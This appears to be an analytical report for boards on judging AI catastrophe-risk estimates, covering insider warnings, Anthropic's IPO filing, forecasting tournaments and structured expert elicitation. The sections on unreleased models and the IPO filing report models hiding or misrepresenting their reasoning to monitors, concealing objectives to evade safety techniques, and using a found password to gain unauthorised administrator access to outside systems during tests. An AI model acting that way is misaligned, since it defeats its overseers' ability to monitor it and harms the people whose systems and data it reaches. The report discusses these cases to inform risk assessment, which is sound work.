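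- competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone
- the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of the whole field deliberately.

The 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not mention extinction, give a probability or a date, or call for a pause. They said the world "may need the option to buy time", and someone who expects never to use that option could still want it. Signing therefore does not show that a person shares Hubinger's estimate.

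Some went further in the 76 personal comments published with the text. These comments express only the views of the people who wrote them. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that people must coordinate to survive.

The signatures are good evidence that worry about losing control of AI extends to people who run research at competing companies. They do not show what share of staff is worried. Estimating that share would require knowing how many employees saw the text and declined to sign.

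### Fears about unreleased models

The most serious claims about current systems come from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

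According to these sources, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

The article gives no figure for "many employees", and its two dozen sources cannot represent two large workforces. One version of the headline calls the models too powerful to "ever" release, which goes beyond the doubts described in the text. But neither company denied the account in its quoted reply. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost.

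The claim is also easier to check than a p(doom), because it concerns models that already exist. Checking it is a job for outside evaluators and auditors with access to those models. The claim also means that a model in a supplier's plans may arrive late or never, so a board that buys AI services should not let its organisation's plans depend on one.

### What insiders know

Staff see things that outsiders cannot, including unreleased models. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its employees were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work, and that it did not plan to release the model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Someone who works with such a model every day can judge how fast AI is improving better than someone who has only the public products.

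That advantage is greatest for forecasts of the next year or two. It is much smaller for predicting whether a superintelligent system would kill everyone, since no company has such a system to observe.

Private knowledge seems to account for little of the published estimates. Hinton's 10% to 20% is close to Hubinger's and Nanda's figures, although he does not work at a frontier company. Amodei gave his 25% a year before Hubinger's post, when the models were considerably weaker. Axios notes that influential people in AI had been giving estimates like Hubinger's for years. If unreleased models were driving the estimates, people with access to them should give visibly different figures from people without it. Insiders may have expected the recent progress and had no reason to change their minds. Even so, the similarity is a reason to ask any insider which observation, if any, changed their estimate.

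### Why insiders speak or stay silent

Many readers took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for marketing, since it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The marketing theory has some merit, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and regulation can be harder on small rivals than on a large company. Safety researchers also have a personal reason to emphasise the danger, because it makes their work more important.

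Employees have other reasons to stay silent. Those who own shares lose money if customers or regulators become alarmed, lawyers can quote a public warning in a lawsuit, and loyalty also discourages speaking out. The Jerusalem Post reported that staff who recorded videos for Palisade said that their fears were sincere and that the companies celebrated people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

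Coxon's case counts against the marketing theory. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He therefore gained nothing from raising the company's value, and he still owned OpenAI shares, which a successful campaign against the industry could make less valuable. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though people also give up money for mistaken beliefs. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners later.

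Self-selection is a bigger problem than insincerity in public statements about AI risk. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1% has no reason to resign over it or record a video about it. By June 2025, at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025).

If worried researchers are more likely to speak in public, public estimates of risk can be much higher than the typical estimate inside a company. Suppose 950 of a company's 1,000 researchers put the risk at 1%, the other 50 put it at 20%, and the worried ones are twenty times as likely to speak in public. Slightly more than half of the public estimates would then be 20%, although the company's average is about 2% and its median is 1%.

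Coxon and Hubinger described their colleagues' beliefs as well as their own. An anonymous poll of all staff could test their claims about colleagues, but the interviews with 25 researchers discussed later are too few to do so. Until a company runs such a poll, public warnings show that some informed people are very worried, but not how common that worry is.

### What Anthropic told investors

In the registration document required for its share sale, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern exists "within our organization", Nolan reports. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company, its directors and the officers who sign such a document if it contains material falsehoods or omissions.

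Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, against 38 out of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at almost 70,000 words, more than four times as long as Meta's when it first sold shares. Length is a poor measure of danger because the section also covers ordinary matters such as losing key staff and paying for unused computers.

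Legal liability makes the warning less informative. Investors may sue over a risk that a company left out but have little reason to sue over one it included, so lawyers tend to include everything. Anthropic had a particular reason to include this warning. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued before the filing that Hubinger's public statements would contradict the company if it played down the danger. A statement that AI "could" do something is also true whether the probability is 0.01% or 25%.

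Statements about past events are more useful to a board because they are either true or false. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills writes that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected further credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

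Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. Insiders' estimates could therefore become less reliable as the systems become more capable. The company also warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer's board should ask how many of its policies a single incident could affect, and a board whose organisation uses AI should not assume that a supplier's insurance would cover the organisation's losses.

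Despite the warnings in its prospectus, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and on 19 November its stock closed its first day of trading 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). This is weak evidence that investors dismissed the danger, because a 1% yearly chance of losing everything lowers the value of a share only about as much as a one-point rise in the yearly return that buyers demand, and high expected profits can easily outweigh that. The price also cannot reflect the full harm of extinction, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested and most of the people at risk own no shares.

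## Forecasting tournaments and panels

Organisers of forecasting tournaments and panels try to get more considered probabilities than those people post on X or give in surveys, where there is no penalty for carelessness. They ask the same people more than once, have them write down their reasons, pay them for accuracy, and recruit superforecasters as a comparison group.

When a panel questions the same people again, a change in the median is more likely to reflect changed minds than a different set of respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated answers may also help to separate real changes of mind from noise. Written reasons let a reader see whether a forecaster considered an obvious objection. Excitement or worry about AI did not lead superforecasters into the field, so comparing their estimates with those of experts gives some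 idea of how much the experts' estimates reflect who enters it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, used these methods in a 2022 tournament and in a panel that began in 2025.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Most of the others studied nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Some summaries reverse the numbers of superforecasters and experts. The summary Hadshar wrote with the institute gives 80 superforecasters in its introduction but 88 in its table of AI forecasts, so the introduction must have the two groups reversed.

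The institute recruited experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks and asking its contacts to pass the invitation on. Karger told 80,000 Hours that this was a "convenience sample", which may not represent experts in general. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI catastrophe is common. According to comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

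The participants went through four stages:

1. Each person gave private forecasts before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined online teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The institute merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and members debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members made their final revisions.

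Participants also explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. A respondent to an ordinary survey may spend a few minutes on the same question.

The organisers spent about six months defining the events. An AI catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, as in the panel's later question. AI extinction meant that AI killed everyone or left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Many survey questions also include futures in which billions of people survive but lose control to machines. Neither tournament definition includes these, so one would expect somewhat lower estimates from the tournament.

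A board can examine the participants' written reasons as well as their estimates. Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that governments would keep AI away from critical systems. Those with high estimates replied that an AI system might act to stop people switching it off, that it might need to succeed only once, and that safety research was advancing more slowly than AI itself.

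### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, the institute set money aside and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule, which rewards people most, on average, for stating what they believe. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance. If she says 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, which is better than the 0.10 she would expect from saying 0% or the 0.13 from saying 30%.

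This method fails for a question about 2100, because few people will work harder for a bonus due in 78 years. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock (2022) therefore recommends also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. The tournament used a version called reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own estimates and were rewarded for how accurately they predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts.

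Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the method on short-range questions. They divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group received no reward for accuracy, another earned money for predicting events, and the third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. Predicting what good forecasters think seems to make people reason more carefully.

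That result comes from questions on which superforecasters have a good record, and they have no such record on human extinction. If they all overlook the same danger, reciprocal scoring pays the most to whoever best predicts their mistaken estimates. The rewards also did not apply directly to the tournament's best-known numbers. Karger says the institute mainly reported people's own long-range estimates, for which it paid nothing.

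The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, while AI experts as a whole put it at 3%. That top fifth consisted of only five people, so the gap is weak evidence for the lower figure. Hadshar explains that the superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting one another. The two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so they may have scored well because they already knew their friends' opinions.

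### The tournament's estimates

These are the median final forecasts for AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate for catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is eight times as high. The experts' 3% for extinction works out at about 0.04% a year, close to the 0.05% implied by the 100-year question in the survey by Grace and colleagues. So after dozens of hours of work and debate, these specialists gave an estimate close to the one other AI researchers gave on a questionnaire. However, only 29 of the specialists answered, and the survey's question also covered disempowerment.

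Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004% by 2100, so experts did not give higher figures for every risk. Scientists can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts from millions of years of evidence, whereas forecasts about AI rest much more on judgement.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high as the superforecasters' estimate.

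Yet the two groups had similar priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the major threats to humanity, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI risk was short of money. In the survey after the tournament, when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these threats, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. For a board, the best use of the next pound therefore depends on how much others already spend on each danger as well as how probable it is.

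### What the debate changed

Between the first and last stages, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on even this change. AI was in the news during those months, and so many experts dropped out that the remaining experts' answers are a poor measure of persuasion.

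Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, especially about distant dates, when no result would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

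That pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Exponential growth looks almost flat at first, so people who disagree completely about 2100 can honestly agree about 2024. If this explains the pattern, short-range results will not quickly settle who was right, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* has since scored 38 of the questions.

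The format may also have hindered persuasion. Participants argued in online comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". But better conditions might not have helped much, since the 22 people in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI and barely converged either.

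### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), regularly surveys a fixed group of people and asks for written reasons, rather than holding one long debate. The institute plans to continue the surveys until 2028. The panel's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. According to *Introducing LEAP*, 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer as comparison groups.

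LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, about 82% of the panel. That response rate is far higher than the 15% for the survey of AI authors, but it leaves out experts who declined to join the panel.

Panel members usually give a range as well as a central estimate. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the total variation in forecasts came from experts' uncertainty about their own answers, and the other half came from disagreement between experts. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if every expert gave the same central estimate.

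The experts' professions explained very little of the disagreement. The institute compared pairs of professional groups on questions about AI progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists, and people from industry did not differ noticeably from the others. This supports the suspicion that inside knowledge contributes little to company staff's long-range estimates, although these questions concerned progress and use rather than harm. A board that wants a range of opinion cannot get it just by inviting one person from each profession.

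The panel's main advantage is that the Forecasting Research Institute can ask it the same questions over time. The institute first repeated a question in the eighth survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It has not yet repeated its harm questions, so the panel's answers cannot show whether experts are becoming more or less worried.

### Wave 9: accidents and mass death

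In the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the experts' median estimates of whether and when it would happen gives a rough overall chance of 31% by 2035 and about 16% by 2031. Most current board directors could therefore see such an event within the next decade.

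Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranking is more useful than the 62% to a company that runs infrastructure, or an insurer that covers it, because it helps them decide which systems to inspect.

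For the death of more than a tenth of humanity because of AI, the Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians from the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

In its headline, the institute says rapid progress increases the risk about fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030, the date closest to a board's planning period, the increase is more than twelvefold. The likely reason is that AI in the slow scenario remains an assistant until 2030 and has little opportunity to kill hundreds of millions of people before then, though it could catch up later. In the rapid scenario, a 1% risk by the end of 2030 is about 0.2% a year, or one chance in 450.

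The superforecasters gave serious AI accidents a 70% chance, slightly higher than the experts did, so they are not simply relaxed about AI. The published summary gives only the experts' figures for mass death. The nearest comparison is the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100 at 2.13% and AI experts put it at 12%. If superforecasters still hold similar views, the two groups disagree mainly about whether AI harm can grow from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions. Most boards can plan for the smaller event without settling that dispute.

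The panel's experts also seem less worried than the tournament's AI experts. Their median for 2100 was 10% assuming rapid progress, so their overall figure is probably lower, while the tournament's AI experts gave 12% without that assumption. One might have expected the panel to be more worried, because AI improved enormously in the four years between the two. The choice of experts may have mattered more than that progress, since the panel includes many economists and policy specialists and the institute recruited its members differently.

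Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of each person's total risk estimate. The median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. People who gave AI a high share argued that it will play some part in almost any future disaster, while those who gave it a low share considered the other dangers substantial in their own right.

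### Wave 9: fraud, government and democracy

Some of the other questions in Wave 9 are easier to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert's forecasts for later years were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

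Experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly. Many named faked videos and voices, automated targeting and personalised messages as the main causes. These totals include crime that involves no AI, but the gap between the scenarios is what experts think faster AI progress would add, about 52% by 2031.

Even the rapid forecast may be too low. It implies that losses will grow by 22% a year, from $21 billion to $70 billion by 2031, but reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The slow forecast implies growth of 14% a year. A finance director could reasonably budget for the rapid forecast, then compare the FBI's total for 2026 with the forecasts of $25 billion and $31 billion.

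Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models. The forecasts therefore don't cover the loss of a model already in use, which is worse for a customer than never receiving it.

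The institute also asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. When the question assumed nothing about AI progress, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those who expected more authoritarian countries argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

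The institute planned to ask about the benefits of AI in its next survey, as a counterpoint to these forecasts.

### The 23% that was not a probability

A board needs the probability of each scenario to combine the slow and rapid figures into one overall risk. The institute seemed to have supplied these probabilities in November 2025, when *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A moderate scenario lay between the two.

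The institute had instead described the three scenarios and asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. Readers of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that an expected share of votes is not the probability of an event. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

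The share of colleagues an expert expects to call progress rapid can be far from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid because people judge the same facts differently. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to do so. Both can forecast a share of 23%, though the first gives rapid progress a probability of zero.

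The critics had also objected that the original wording dropped the phrase "best matching". A world can best match the rapid scenario without including everything the scenario describes, such as AI that writes prize-winning novels and finds new cures for cancer.

The institute asked experts to predict how panellists would vote in 2030 because nobody can look up whether progress was "rapid", and a vote count gives it a result against which to score and reward forecasts. One of the panel's designers at first defended reporting the answers as probabilities, but by early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. They now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. An automatic summary posted under the announcement still gives the figure as a 23% chance.

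Because of the correction, a board using Wave 9 cannot weight the slow and rapid estimates by the 23% and 28%, and has to decide for itself which scenario is closer. Panel members already disagreed in 2025 about whether AI had reached the slow scenario. Some thought it had, while one critic thought that scenario was close to human-level AI. If AI had reached the slow scenario by then, the slow figures would describe five years with hardly any further progress, and a cautious board should give more weight to the rapid ones.

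### Percentages and odds

The institute's most troubling result comes from an experiment on college graduates, which Grace and colleagues cite. The institute first asked 912 graduates the tournament's questions about extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, each between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers.

The institute then went back to these people with a different form. It listed ten events with known odds, including:

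- tails on the flip of a coin: 1 in 2
- death by lightning at some point in life: 1 in 300,000
- a newborn baby becoming US president: 1 in 10 million.

When respondents then filled in the blank in "1 in X", the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000.

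The lower figures are not necessarily closer to what people believe, because a list that includes odds of 1 in 10 million encourages very low answers. When the institute later removed the rarest events, several people chose the lowest odds still on the list, perhaps to mean "as unlikely as anything you can name". The experiment also cannot show whether the change of scale or the added examples had the larger effect, because the institute introduced both at the same time.

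Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Both groups were able to give very small probabilities in the tournament, which partly supports this view. Superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, and experts put natural extinction at 0.004%. Still, even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one on the public would cut a 3% estimate to well under 0.01%.

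Comparisons with familiar risks can also make estimates more accurate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger asked the presenter, Luisa Rodriguez, for the odds that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. One case is weak evidence, but a board can use the same exercise. Before it accepts an expert's estimate of 2%, it can ask the expert to restate it as "1 in 50", name familiar risks that are about as likely, and say whether they still stand by the number.

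## Structured expert estimates of single harms

Risk analysts were collecting probabilities from experts decades before the first forecasting tournament about AI. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, list uses in nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. These methods are generally called structured elicitation, and they follow a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them. The analyst picks one harm and defines it precisely enough that two people looking back would agree on whether it had happened, or how large it was.

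### Private estimates, discussion and revision

In a Delphi study, experts answer privately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. This lets them share what they know without the most senior or talkative person settling the result. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation between the two rounds. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out five steps:

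1. The analyst recruits a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate.
3. The analyst combines the estimates and gives each person feedback.
4. The experts discuss the question with a facilitator.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the analyst combines these.

For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the true value lies between them. One expert may be 60% sure of the range 10 to 50 and another 90% sure, so the analyst has to account for the stated confidence before comparing or combining their answers.

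Suppose an analyst asks an insurer and an IT manager how many of a country's hospitals will lose a full day's work to a cyberattack next year. The insurer says 3 and the IT manager says 40. When the two discuss their answers, they discover that the IT manager was counting every hospital that would have to cancel an appointment, and he lowers his answer to 6. Without the discussion, the analyst would have reported the average of their first answers, 21.5, which neither of them believed.

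Discussion can also make estimates worse. If a persuasive speaker convinces the group of something false, the second estimates will be close together and wrong. A board that commissions such a study should ask for both rounds of estimates and the arguments that led people to change their estimates.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends structured elicitation because structure reduces bias and makes judgements more accurate and easier to inspect. No single protocol has become standard. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for healthcare decisions alone.

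### Cooke's classical model

A careful discussion does not show which participants are good at judging their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the "classical model" in the 1980s to test this and to give better-performing experts more influence. The test uses seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. In a study on food-borne illness, for example, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. An expert should be able to give a sensible range, though nobody expects her to know the exact number.

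The expert answers each question with three numbers. She gives a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bands. If she is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of true values will fall in the bottom band, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% in the top band.

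Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formulas. The analyst first measures how far the expert's results are from the expected shares:

*D* = 2*M* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

Here *M* is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in a band, *p* is the expected share (0.05 or 0.45), and Σ is the sum over the four bands. An empty band adds zero. The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance. Statistical software computes it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A higher *C* is better, unlike a higher Brier score.

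An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The information score for a question is

*I* = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *r*)

where *r* is the share of the whole possible range that each band takes up. On a question about a percentage, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score. The analyst averages *I* over the questions. An expert's weight is then *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a chosen cut-off, and the analyst scales the weights to add up to 100%.

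Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about percentages. Expert A's ranges are all 40 points wide, such as 30 to 70, and Expert B's are all 20 points wide, such as 40 to 60.

| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5% point | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% points | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% point | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
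| *D* | | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score *C* | | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score *I* | | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| *C* × *I* | | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | | 100% | 0% |

Expert B was 90% sure of each range, yet six of the ten true values fell outside. Even without a cut-off, B would get less than 0.5% of the weight. Narrow ranges help only an expert who is also reasonably calibrated. If B's four bands had contained 1, 6, 2 and 1 of the true values, B's calibration score would have been 0.39, and the two experts would have had almost equal weights.

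Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into the difference between 0.83 and 0.39, since both experts would count as well calibrated. With ten questions, 0.83 is the highest score anyone can get, because a perfect score would require half a true value to fall in a band. The chi-squared calculation is also only approximate with so few questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, in the same format as the questions the analyst cares about and preferably on the same subject.

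Analysts often try several cut-offs and keep the one that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions. This can leave only one expert with any weight, so a board that receives a "panel estimate" made this way should ask how many experts' answers went into it.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Most experts do badly on this test. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies done before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. Cooke and colleagues found about the same share among 530 experts answering questions from their own fields in 49 later studies. Combining experts' answers helps a great deal. Of 222 combined answers from 74 studies, some weighting experts equally and others by performance, only 6.7% scored below 0.05.

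It is harder to establish whether performance weights are better than equal ones. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two in 33 studies, and performance weights scored higher in all but one. That comparison favored performance weights, because they were tested on the same seed questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. Performance weights still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. When Cooke and colleagues extended this test to 49 studies, performance weights scored higher in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring higher in at least 42 studies would be less than one in five million.

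Performance weights improved on equal weights by giving narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfect assessor would average 0.5. A study with ten seed questions leaves only two for the test, so any one study's result is very noisy. In the San Diego study, performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how Colson and Cooke divided the questions.

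Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to test the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the test with more studies and found a significant advantage across 28 studies combined, but no significant advantage when they included 40.

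Cooke objects that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the expert who expects heads, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of the 50% it would get under equal weights. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always shift toward the expert who is worse at predicting the removed toss. This is a sound objection to Clemen's test, though it does not show that performance weights are better.

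Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned the case for weighting experts unequally. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, objected that Bolger and Rowe had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analysed 6,761 expert forecasts. They found that performance varied more with the question than with the expert, and that weights from another scoring rule were competitive with the classical model's.

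There is better evidence that some experts are more skilled than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts who differed only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of panels.

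For a board that wants only a best guess, most of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges, and less from weighting the experts by performance. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' middle values, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they combined the full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. Combining the ranges therefore reduced the error by 32% with equal weights and by 39% with performance weights. Their paper calls the larger reduction 65%, but that is how much larger the error was when they averaged the middle values. Cooke (2008) had earlier found no significant difference between the two kinds of weights in how close the middle values came to the truth.

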